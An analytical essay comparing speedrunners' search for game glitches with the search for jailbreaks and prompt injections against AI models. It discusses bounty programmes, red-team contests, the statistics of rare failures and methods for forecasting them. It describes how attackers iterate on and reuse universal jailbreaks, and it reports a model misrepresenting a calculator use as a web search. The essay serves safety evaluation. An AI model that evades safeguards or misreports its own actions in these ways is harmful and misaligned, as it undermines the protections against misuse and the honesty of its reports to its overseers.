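In *We Call This Controller Skip*, Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) tried a modest version of this with a training game for speedrunners of *Celeste*. Spikes in the game kill the player's character only if the character is moving towards them, so runners can jump up through spikes from below, touch the floor and jump again. The researchers' program generated random input files, played each one from the same starting point and scored the result. It rediscovered the trick after a short series of runs.

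Cook and colleagues point out that this is much easier than finding a new glitch. To make the program look for another way across the spikes, they would have to rule out the one they already knew, which is hard because a player can perform the same trick with many different timings and any number of irrelevant button presses. A glitch hunter must also work out whether a new glitch is useful and whether a person could perform it. The usual set-up of game-playing AI can also hide glitches. One *Mario* competition let programs choose an action only 25 times a second, too slowly for tricks that require an exact frame in a game running at 60 frames a second.

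Programs that learn from a score have found exploits nobody asked them to look for. In 2018, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter reported that a program they trained on the arcade game *Q\*bert* learned a series of apparently aimless jumps that kept the first level from ending and earned it close to a million points.

Developers now search for such faults on purpose. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts trained a computer-controlled ice hockey player to score against the goalkeeper in a development version of *NHL 26*. They limited its reactions so that a person could copy what it learned. In 20 separate attempts, an ordinary learning program always settled on one of two ways to score.

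Their method addresses the problem Cook and colleagues raised. After each round of training, they note the type of shot the program has learned and where it shoots from. In later rounds, the program earns nothing for the same type of shot from within two metres of that spot, so it has to find something else. Thirty rounds took 48 hours on one computer. When they first showed results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The team had used an old version of the game in which those exploits still worked. This is good evidence that a program can repeat human testers' discoveries with little computing, though it does not show that a program can surpass the testers. The method also depends on someone deciding in advance what makes two exploits different, which is easy for hockey shots and much harder for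 *Super Mario World*.

Language models might supply some of the missing judgement. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps, on nine games. In two of the three tests, an agent wrote a complete list of inputs for a run, found out how far the run got, and edited the list, usually for 200 rounds. This is close to how people build a tool-assisted speedrun. No agent equalled a human record, and even the best took more than twice as long on average. The closest result was in *SuperTux*, a simple platform game, where runs took 18% longer than the record.

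Having a working run to replay sometimes held the agents back. On one level, Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven agents a slow but successful route of 9,498 frames. The agents polished that route instead of looking for a better one, and none shortened it by more than 12%. When six of the models had to start from scratch, five found routes about four to five times faster than their own edited versions.

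The agents had exact replay, so their results show that replay alone is not enough. They also had far fewer attempts than many people take, and might have done better with more. *Submission #10765* (Challenger, 2026), for example, lists 62,095 rerecords for about seven minutes of *Prince of Persia*.

Exploiters can also search for bugs without playing the game. Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports Fiedler's warning that AI can now find security bugs in games' code.

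### Searching a model that gives varying answers

People who attack hosted AI models lack most of these tools. The comparison below is an inference from how the two kinds of system work, because none of the glitch hunters above discusses chatbots.

Randomness is one obstacle to replay, though games have it too. One glitch in *Super Mario 64* requires Yoshi to wander onto a particular part of a roof, and Forward and colleagues note that players achieve this by manipulating the game's random numbers. The console calculates these numbers from its own state, so players who repeat the same inputs from the same state get the same result. Users of a hosted model can't control its random choice of words in this way.

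This makes it much harder to isolate a cause. A glitch hunter can change one button press, replay the scene once, and know whether that press mattered. But if one version of an attack on a model works 10% of the time and another works 20%, an attacker would need about 200 attempts with each to be reasonably confident of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Testing ten changes separately would take thousands of attempts.

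Random answers make attacks hard to understand, but they are less of a problem for an attacker who only wants a result and can keep trying. If an attack works one time in 20 and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

Attackers also lack anything like a memory viewer. In the TASVideos thread, one player found ways through walls in *Trip World* by watching the character's speed value in the game's memory, which showed when an enemy had pushed the character slightly. The player could see progress before anything useful happened on the screen. If a hosted model refuses two similarly worded requests, the attacker cannot easily tell whether one came closer to success.

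The provider can log every attempt, and hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden request are easy to spot. Buchanan, by contrast, could spend 12 hours on a single Mario movement without anyone objecting. The provider may also change the model or its filters before the attacker has finished. Someone in the TASVideos thread had a similar problem when documenting the rules and bugs of *Hearthstone*, an online card game whose makers kept changing it, and called this one of the annoying things about working on "a living game as opposed to something set in stone".

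Attackers of models have one advantage over the *Wind Waker* runners. Girtana1 needed special software to record the inputs that got through the barrier, whereas a chatbot user already has a complete written record of what they typed. An attacker can start a new conversation and send the same words, or change a few. Resending the same words reproduces the input exactly, but not the random sampling that produced the model's reply.

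Users of an open-weight model can save its state at any word, inspect every internal number, and set the random draws so that a run repeats, apart from small differences between computers. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can alter directly, because these attackers can remove the safeguards altogether and may not need to look for an exploit. Some attacks found on open-weight models also work on hosted ones, much as a trick found in an emulator may work on a real console.

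Davies's figures from December 2025 suggest that hosted models are not very hard to break, even without a private copy. For one model, the team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The newest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. The team had specialist skills and two years of practice. It also works with the companies it tests, so it probably had less to fear from logs and closed accounts than a criminal would. Even so, its work took hours, while *Wind Waker* players needed years to do something comparable.

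One likely reason is that a jailbreak can succeed in many more ways than these game exploits can, so precision matters less. The *Wind Waker* players had to get past one particular barrier, and the credits warp fails if Mario is slightly out of place. A person can put the same request to a language model in countless ways, and many different answers may be good enough. This fits a 2025 result from Nasr and colleagues, in which creative people with no control over a model's random draws did better than automated search.

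Players who duplicate items in online games also find faults in the company's server without having a copy of it to rewind.

Exact replay therefore seems to matter more for how elaborate the best glitches are than for how many glitches people find. Players find many of the starting points through luck and curiosity. Replay lets them connect these into long sequences in which every step depends on the one before, and without it the 42-second credits warp would be almost impossible. Such long, fragile exploits should be rare on a hosted model. The exploits people do find there will tend to be those that still work when the details vary, which are also the easiest for others to copy.

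## Can testing before release find what the public will find?

A developer wants to find these easily copied exploits before the public does. Its testers can inspect the model's internals and attack it without losing their accounts. But the testers are few and have only weeks or months, while the public can keep looking for as long as the model stays in use.

### The gap in scale

Suppose a fault appears with probability *p* each time someone uses a system, regardless of what happens in other uses. The chance that *n* uses all avoid the fault is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

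If a fault appears once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999999<sup>10,000</sup>) of producing it at least once. In 100 million uses, which a popular model could reach very quickly, it should appear about 100 times.

A clean set of tests puts a limit on how common a fault can be. If *m* tests produce no failures, the usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of *m* clean tests. Setting (1 − p)<sup>m</sup> = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/m. After 10,000 clean tests, a fault could still occur three times in 10,000 uses, or 30,000 times in 100 million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests.

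Developers can narrow the gap by automating the tests and making them resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes anonymised conversations that people had with an older model, removes the older model's last reply from each and has the new model write another. A separate model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

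When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time on the same categories. Predicting exact rates was harder, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might reduce.

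OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that even its large simulation, built from old conversations, cannot measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that limit would appear about 500 times in 100 million messages. OpenAI therefore still uses red teams and targeted tests to look for rarer dangers. The old conversations also cannot contain attacks that people will invent for the new model.

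### Why attackers do not fit the formula

The formula treats every use as a random draw with the same chance of failure. That is a fair approximation for people asking about recipes or tax returns, but attackers choose their inputs and change them after each refusal. An attacker may find, on the hundredth try, an input that ordinary users would type once in a billion messages.

Attackers also share what works. Suppose a fault appears once in a million ordinary uses, and someone who encounters it posts the method online. If 50,000 others each try it once and it works half the time, they will cause 25,000 failures, compared with the 100 that the formula predicts for 100 million independent uses. For a developer worried about lasting harm, how soon someone finds and publishes an exploit may matter more than how often ordinary users encounter it.

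Sharing can also make a crowd less thorough than its size suggests. If a million people paste in the same failed jailbreak, they have tested only one idea. A provider whose model has handled a billion messages without a failure has less reason for confidence than 3/m implies, because many of those messages are similar and few are serious attacks.

Testers can adapt too, so a skilled red team may find in an afternoon something that millions of random prompts would miss. But it is hard to turn the team's results into a probability of failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teams concentrate on prompts that cause failures, so their results show where and how a model fails but not how likely it is to fail on prompts in general.

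### Game betas

Game companies often try to find what the public will find by releasing a beta, a trial version that outside players use before the launch. A beta gives the company many more testers than it could employ, and they play as customers do.

*The Elder Scrolls Online* came out for PC on 4 April 2014 after a lengthy beta, according to GameSpot's *The Elder Scrolls Online players discover serious item duping exploit*. Two weeks later, a Reddit thread drew wide attention to a fault that let players copy items through the guild bank, which is storage shared by a group of players. One player in the thread said the fault was simple enough to trigger by accident. GamesRadar's *Has The Elder Scrolls Online's duping bug doomed its economy?* reported a dozen or more YouTube videos explaining the method. The developer, ZeniMax, switched off the guild banks and fixed the fault.

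PC Gamer's *The Elder Scrolls Online item duplication bug* found a saved copy of a deleted forum thread in which players said they had heard of the bug during the spring beta or even the previous autumn. Some claimed to have reported it repeatedly. In a statement printed on 19 April in Game Informer's *Bethesda Offers Statement Regarding Item Duping Bug In The Elder Scrolls Online* (2014), the company said it had identified the bug the day before and acted quickly. The statement did not address the claims about earlier reports.

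The players had a grievance, but several of them described the same history, and their account seems more likely to be right than wrong. If it is right, the beta worked as a test and the company failed to act on the result, so more testers would not have helped. Otherwise, a long public trial missed a fault that people could trigger by accident.

More recently, *World of Warcraft* added Decor Duels, a mode in which players disguise themselves as furniture while others hunt for them. The mode ran on the game's public test server before launch, with five players on each side, according to an interview in Icy Veins' *Decor Duels in Patch 12.0.5*. PC Gamer's *Blizzard forgot to turn off X-ray vision* reports that soon after launch, players noticed that an existing ability for tracking humanoids still worked, so hunters could follow dots on a map instead of studying the furniture. Testers may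 have missed this or reported it to no effect.

Neither fault was rare or required much skill, so better testing or better handling of reports could have caught both. A fault is harder to catch when it is so rare that no reasonable number of tests will show it.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Counting failures discards information, because a model that refuses a request may have come close to answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to forecast failures that never appeared in testing. They measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and answers it once, the elicitation probability is 0.001, but a tester who sends the query once will almost certainly record a pass.

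The next step is to see how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use for extreme values such as floods:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher score means a more dangerous query.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set. For each one, estimate *S*(ψ), the fraction of all queries that would score higher.
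3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log *S*(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* should exceed. Setting *S* = 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The method in effect assumes that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in 10,000, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in 1,000. Then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 queries, so the most dangerous of those should succeed about 2% of the time.

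Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these and compared them with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the version of each from before safety training.

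They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the larger set. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply if someone sends every query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>), which is the earlier formula with each query given its own probability.

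For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve, which uses all the test scores instead of only the highest ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
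| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

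Most of these results concern the probability that a model will produce one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any replies. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

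The attackers in these experiments do not adapt, which is an important limitation. The test queries and the later queries come from the same source, and nobody changes a query after seeing a refusal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust to the model, but they leave this for later work. They also did not test an extrapolation to the billions of queries a deployed model receives.

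Two papers from 2026 suggest how much this restriction matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports reliable forecasts of worst-query risk, using 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each. But the researchers used 30% of these 7,725 queries to forecast the risk in the other 70%, a set only a little more than twice as large. Because the split was random, almost all the queries in the larger set were probably rewordings of requests in the smaller one.

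In the other paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts from real people and got a much worse result. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A first word is a crude measure of harm, but because the errors were all in the same direction, these forecasts look risky to use as a safety margin.

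Schwarzer and Niekum explain how such an error can arise. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusual and very effective kind of attack. A test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. A deployment with millions of prompts will contain hundreds of the unusual kind, and they may lie far above the line. No method of fitting the line can prevent this error if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the unusual ones. Jones and colleagues may have had this problem less often because one model, following one instruction, wrote all their queries for a given substance, which probably made the queries more alike than prompts from real users.

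Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. However, the training data included the rare kinds of attack that appeared in the final test, so the method offers little protection against the new kinds that creative attackers invent.

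Eshra and colleagues move towards rare failures in stages instead of extrapolating. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produced the most extreme replies, and generate variations whose replies are at least as extreme. If they keep a tenth at each of three stages, they reach a region that contains one prompt in 1,000. If half the prompts there cross the danger threshold, the estimate is one in 2,000. With as few as 200 replies, they could estimate how often a model, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce an absurdly long answer. But their prompts are strings of word fragments generated by a mathematical procedure, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. The method reduces the number of replies needed to measure a rare failure, but it doesn't show which prompts the public will write.

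### A selected group and an open crowd

Anthropic has had both invited testers and the public test closely related safeguards. These safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, filter inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that other models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty programme in which selected people tried to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of a public demonstration that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025.

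| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 applied, 405 invited, about 183 active | Open to anyone, 339 counted |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Recorded attempts | 113 reports | Over 300,000 chat interactions |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
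| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grading, with repeated tries |
| Prizes on offer | Up to $15,000 a report | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first successes, announced on the third day |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The number of hours spent on the bounty is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. More than 339 people may have tried the demonstration, since that figure includes only those who passed the first question.

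No report in the bounty contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail a model without safeguards would give. At full detail, the best participant got six answers by combining several reports. In the demonstration, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and one of them had what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

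The experts and the public attacked different systems, so the results don't show that the public found what the experts had missed. The prototype in the experts' bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The public demonstration probably used the later version that Sharma and colleagues describe, which also focused on chemical weapons and increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic adds that the automatic grader made the public's task easier than a criminal's, since a criminal would have to test dangerous instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the filters.

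Chance could also explain the difference. If both groups found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, the bounty would have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. One success against zero is too little evidence to show that an open crowd is better.

The bounty also exposed a flaw that its headline result leaves out. One participant appeared to have a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the filter. After the filter flagged a reply as harmful, users could still receive up to 128 more tokens, the word fragments a model produces. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but an attacker could have used it anyway, so finding it before release was a success for outside testing.

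Later bounties better show how rare these discoveries are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red teamers sent 695,000 queries to a system of the older design and found 13 serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions. That is about one per 53,000 queries. At that rate, a test of 10,000 similar queries would find no serious vulnerabilities 83% of the time.

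Anthropic then ran a bounty on a redesigned system. Participants sent 569,000 queries, but no one found a jailbreak that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

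## Does the supply of exploits run out?

When a long search stops producing exploits, the searchers may have found nearly all of them, or they may have run out of ideas. A developer deciding whether to keep testing needs to know which is true. Speedrunning offers some evidence, because thousands of people have spent years searching the same unchanging programs.

### Fifty records in one game

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) measured how much each new world record improves on the last. They took their data from speedrun.com, a large online leaderboard, where a category is one game played under one set of rules. Among the site's 100 most popular games in October 2022, they found 25 categories with at least 50 world records each, 1,731 in total.

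They numbered the records in each category, so that R<sub>t</sub> is the time of record number *t*, and fitted this equation:

log log(R<sub>t</sub> / R<sub>t+1</sub>) = α + β log t + ε

When an improvement is small, the ratio of the old record to the new one is slightly above 1, and its logarithm is close to the fraction of time saved. Taking the logarithm again turns a power law into a straight line. The number α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly later improvements shrink, and ε is random variation. Without ε, the equation becomes log(R<sub>t</sub> / R<sub>t+1</sub>) = e<sup>α</sup>t<sup>β</sup>.

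Erdil and Sevilla estimated an average α of −2.03 and an average β of −1.30 from the first ten records in each category. For the first improvement, e<sup>−2.03</sup> is about 0.13, so the record falls by about 12%. The formula gives 0.7% for the tenth improvement (0.13 × 10<sup>−1.30</sup>) and 0.08% for the fiftieth.

The figure for the fiftieth improvement comes from extending the line far beyond the records used to fit it. When Erdil and Sevilla used the first 50 records instead, they got an α of −2.48 and a β of −0.93, which imply a slower decline.

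| Improvement | Typical saving, estimated from 10 records | Typical saving, estimated from 50 records | Second estimate applied to a one-hour record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12% | 8% | Nearly 5 minutes |
| 10th | 0.7% | 1% | 35 seconds |
| 50th | 0.08% | 0.2% | 8 seconds |

Someone who had seen only the first ten records would therefore have expected the fiftieth improvement to be less than half as large as it typically was. An early slowdown can make a search look closer to its end than it is.

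The value of β also determines whether record times approach a limit. If β is below −1, improvements shrink so fast that their total is limited. The estimate from ten records implies that times would never fall below about 60% of the first record. If β is −1 or higher, the equation has no limit above zero. The estimates from 50 records cluster so close to −1 that Erdil and Sevilla could not tell which case is typical. Every game takes some time to finish, so a limit must exist, but players may approach it very slowly. With the second pair of numbers, it would take roughly 500 records to halve the first time.

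Records also arrive more steadily than they would if each attempt were a random draw from the same pool. With random draws, a record in the best 10% of possible attempts would take about ten attempts to beat. The new record would be in roughly the best 5%, so beating it would take about 20. On average, the wait would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. Erdil and Sevilla found that the actual waits stayed constant or grew slowly.

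Records may keep coming because players combine old discoveries. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that *N* ideas can form 2<sup>N</sup> combinations, so 20 tricks give more than a million sets to try. Erdil and Sevilla are wary of this explanation, because a theory that lets the number of attempts grow freely can fit almost any series of records. Records could also keep coming without any new glitches, either because players improve with practice or because new players join.

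### Sudden jumps

In a few of the 25 categories, slow progress suddenly became fast. Erdil and Sevilla left these changes for later research because no category seemed to have more than one, and they had too few examples to test a theory. They did not look for the causes, but a new glitch is an obvious candidate.

The credits warp in *Super Mario World* shows how much time a single exploit can save. SethBling completed a run by hand in just under six minutes, and a later variation took less than one. That cut the time by more than 80%, about ten times as much as even a first improvement typically does. Nobody could have predicted it from a series of improvements that each saved a few seconds.

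Large improvements become less common as a category ages, but sizes still vary widely around the average. At any point in a series, 95% of improvements fall in a range whose top is about 54 times its bottom. Erdil and Sevilla tested their equation on 1,481 improvements that came after the tenth record. It missed by 0.59 percentage points on average, compared with 0.77 for a forecast that the record would never change. A few very large improvements caused most of the squared error, and none of the methods they tried predicted those well.

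These records measure the supply of glitches only indirectly. A runner can set a record with a new glitch, a better route or cleaner play of an old route, and the time alone does not show which. The later savings of a few seconds may have come mostly from skill. The study also cannot show how often a search ends early, because a category whose players gave up after 12 records could not appear in the data. Erdil and Sevilla got similar results from 53 categories in the 1,000 most popular games, but each of those categories also had at least 50 records.

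### Why rare faults last

Software reliability theory models individual faults. Suppose fault *i* appears on average E<sub>i</sub> times per hour of use, and testers repair each fault as soon as they see it. The chance that fault *i* survives *t* hours of testing is e<sup>−E<sub>i</sub>t</sup>. The program's expected failure rate after those *t* hours is the sum of E<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−E<sub>i</sub>t</sup> over all its faults.

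If all the faults are equally common, testing gets rid of them quickly. For example, a program might have 60 faults, each of which appears on average once in 100 hours of testing. After 1,000 hours, each fault has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of remaining undetected, so the testers have almost certainly found all 60.

Now suppose the 60 faults differ widely. Ten of them each appear once in 10 hours, ten once in 100 hours, and so on up to ten that each appear once in a million hours. After 1,000 hours of testing, the program still fails about once every 213 hours. After 10,000 hours, it fails about once every 2,130 hours. Ten times as much testing has made the program ten times as reliable, so its failure rate is proportional to 1/t, where t is the testing time.

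This happens because, after *t* hours of testing, most of the remaining failures come from faults that appear about once in *t* hours. Testers have already removed the more common faults, and the rarer ones seldom appear. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) derived the 1/t result in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* while studying software that companies improve through successive releases. The result implies that a company needs about a million hours of testing if it wants a program to run for a million hours between failures. The failure rate falls faster only once testers reach the rarest faults, which in a large program may take longer than anyone is willing to test.

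The same sum gives the number of faults the testers will find. In the example, each tenfold increase in testing uncovers about ten new faults, so the supply lasts a long time, but each batch of ten takes ten times as much testing as the one before. This is close to what the cost view predicts, although nobody has shown that faults in games or AI models are distributed this way.

Suppose the developer of a program with a failure rate of 1/t publishes its code, and everyone can then find every fault ten times as fast. After 1,000 hours, testers have removed as many faults as they otherwise would have in 10,000. But an attacker can also find each remaining fault ten times as fast, so the two effects cancel out and the attacker still finds one failure every 213 hours. Anderson argues on this basis in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that making attacks easier or harder to find helps attackers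 and defenders equally.

The argument depends on defenders being able to fix the flaws they find. The developer of an open-weight model can't install a fix in other people's copies, so publishing the weights helps attackers more than the argument implies.

### Why new people find what others missed

The formula gives each fault one rate, but the rate depends on who is looking. Suppose a fault would appear once in a million hours for a tester with ordinary habits and once in 100 hours for someone who plays in an unusual way. The tester has a 0.1% chance of finding it in 1,000 hours, while the unusual player has a 63% chance of finding it in 100.

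Companies that pay bug bounties depend on such differences. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues found that a researcher's chance of discovering another bug in the same programme falls quickly. Larger rewards can do little to offset this, so companies have a reason to recruit as many people as possible. It also gives researchers an incentive to move to new programmes, where easy bugs remain.

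A team may stop finding exploits because it has run out of ideas, even though more exploits exist. For example, experts found universal jailbreaks that participants in Anthropic's last bounty had missed.

The number of failed attempts can be misleading for the same reason. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. He thinks that developers' training against these attacks is making them much harder to carry out, but warns that the 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

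### Public contests to attack AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has run several large public contests in which people try to make AI agents break their rules or take harmful actions. The agents work in simulated settings, such as a shop or an office with email.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. Contestants attacked the agents both in conversation and through prompt injection, and they broke every model in every scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest limited to prompt injection, with 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. In most of these scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack.

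Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the latest contest, in November 2026, and the totals in the last row, which are apparently for the same contest.

| Contest | Contestants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Published March 2026 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
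| November 2026 | 4,508 | 26 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

The three rates are close, but they do not show that security has stood still, because the contests used different models and scenarios, and the organisers had good reason to choose scenarios that were neither too easy nor too hard. The rates also depend on the denominator. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% for the 2025 contest because they divide by user sessions instead of attempts.

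Comparisons between models in the same contest are more informative. In the contest published in March 2026, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2026, it ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and not statistically significant link between a model's resistance and its general ability. They think a developer's training methods matter more.

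### What a straight line can show

For each model, Dziemian and colleagues also plotted the running total of successful attacks against the number of attempts. The lines were roughly straight, so contestants succeeded about as often at the end as at the beginning. They conclude that even the most resistant models remain vulnerable under sustained attack.

That conclusion is sound, but a straight line does not show that the supply of exploits is endless, because contestants reusing a single exploit could produce the same line. If one method works three times in 100, people who keep using it will have about 300 successes after 10,000 attempts and about 3,000 after 100,000.

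The counting rules allowed this because Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack only if it was an exact copy of another one aimed at the same model in the same scenario. A contestant could therefore score again by changing one word or by sending the same text to a second model. The researchers acknowledge that some people made many attempts with a single strategy, but they kept these attempts because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

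Contestants also had reasons to reuse attacks. The 2025 contest awarded some prizes for the total number of successes, so someone with a working attack could earn more by reusing it than by looking for another. Both contests introduced new scenarios in stages, which gave contestants new targets for old attacks. The developers did not fix the models during the contests, so an attack that worked on the first day would generally still work on the last.

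For several models, successes began to come faster after somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had found an effective strategy and then applied it repeatedly. For two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the speedup coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked widely with small changes. The successes may therefore include a few real discoveries and a great deal of reuse.

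The contests were also short, so a straight line over three weeks doesn't rule out a decline that takes years to appear. A month is long enough for people to use up their first ideas, but players looked for a way through the barrier in *The Wind Waker* for about five years.

A contest with different rules showed the opposite pattern. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day event with 217 active players and 11 fixed tasks, each of which counted only once per team. Players solved tasks fastest in the first 48 hours, and then the totals levelled off.

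This does not show that exploits were running out, either. All but four of the active teams solved the easiest task, so few teams were left to add to its curve. The hardest task is more informative, since 170 teams opened it and only 74 solved it, but the other 96 may have given up or run out of time. Some of the successful teams also got around a feature the organisers had expected them to use, so what the organisers counted as one task had more than one solution.

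The 2026 data contain a similar count. Contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, so that total could not rise however many attacks remained. They made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 19,600 against Gemini, and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. A longer contest might have added to the 13, but some of the other 24 scenarios may have been beyond any method the contestants knew.

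### New kinds and new instances

These counts lead to different answers because they do not separate new kinds of exploit from new instances of an old kind. An instance is one input that works. In practice, two instances can be counted as the same kind if a single repair would stop both. A player who passes through the same wall at two heights has found two instances, but probably one kind. The 237 *Super Mario* glitches that Forward and colleagues studied fell under 32 types of programming mistake, although glitches of the same type may need separate repairs.

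For language models, the supply of individual attacks is effectively unlimited. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the space of possible attacks in natural language as "enormous". Anyone with a working attack can usually change a few words without breaking it. It is much harder to determine whether there are also many kinds of attack.

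A few kinds of attack seem to account for many successes. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one contestant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zou and colleagues describe an attack from the 2025 contest that could be reused across scenarios. With only the request changed, it worked in 58% of scenarios on one model and in at least a third of them on four others.

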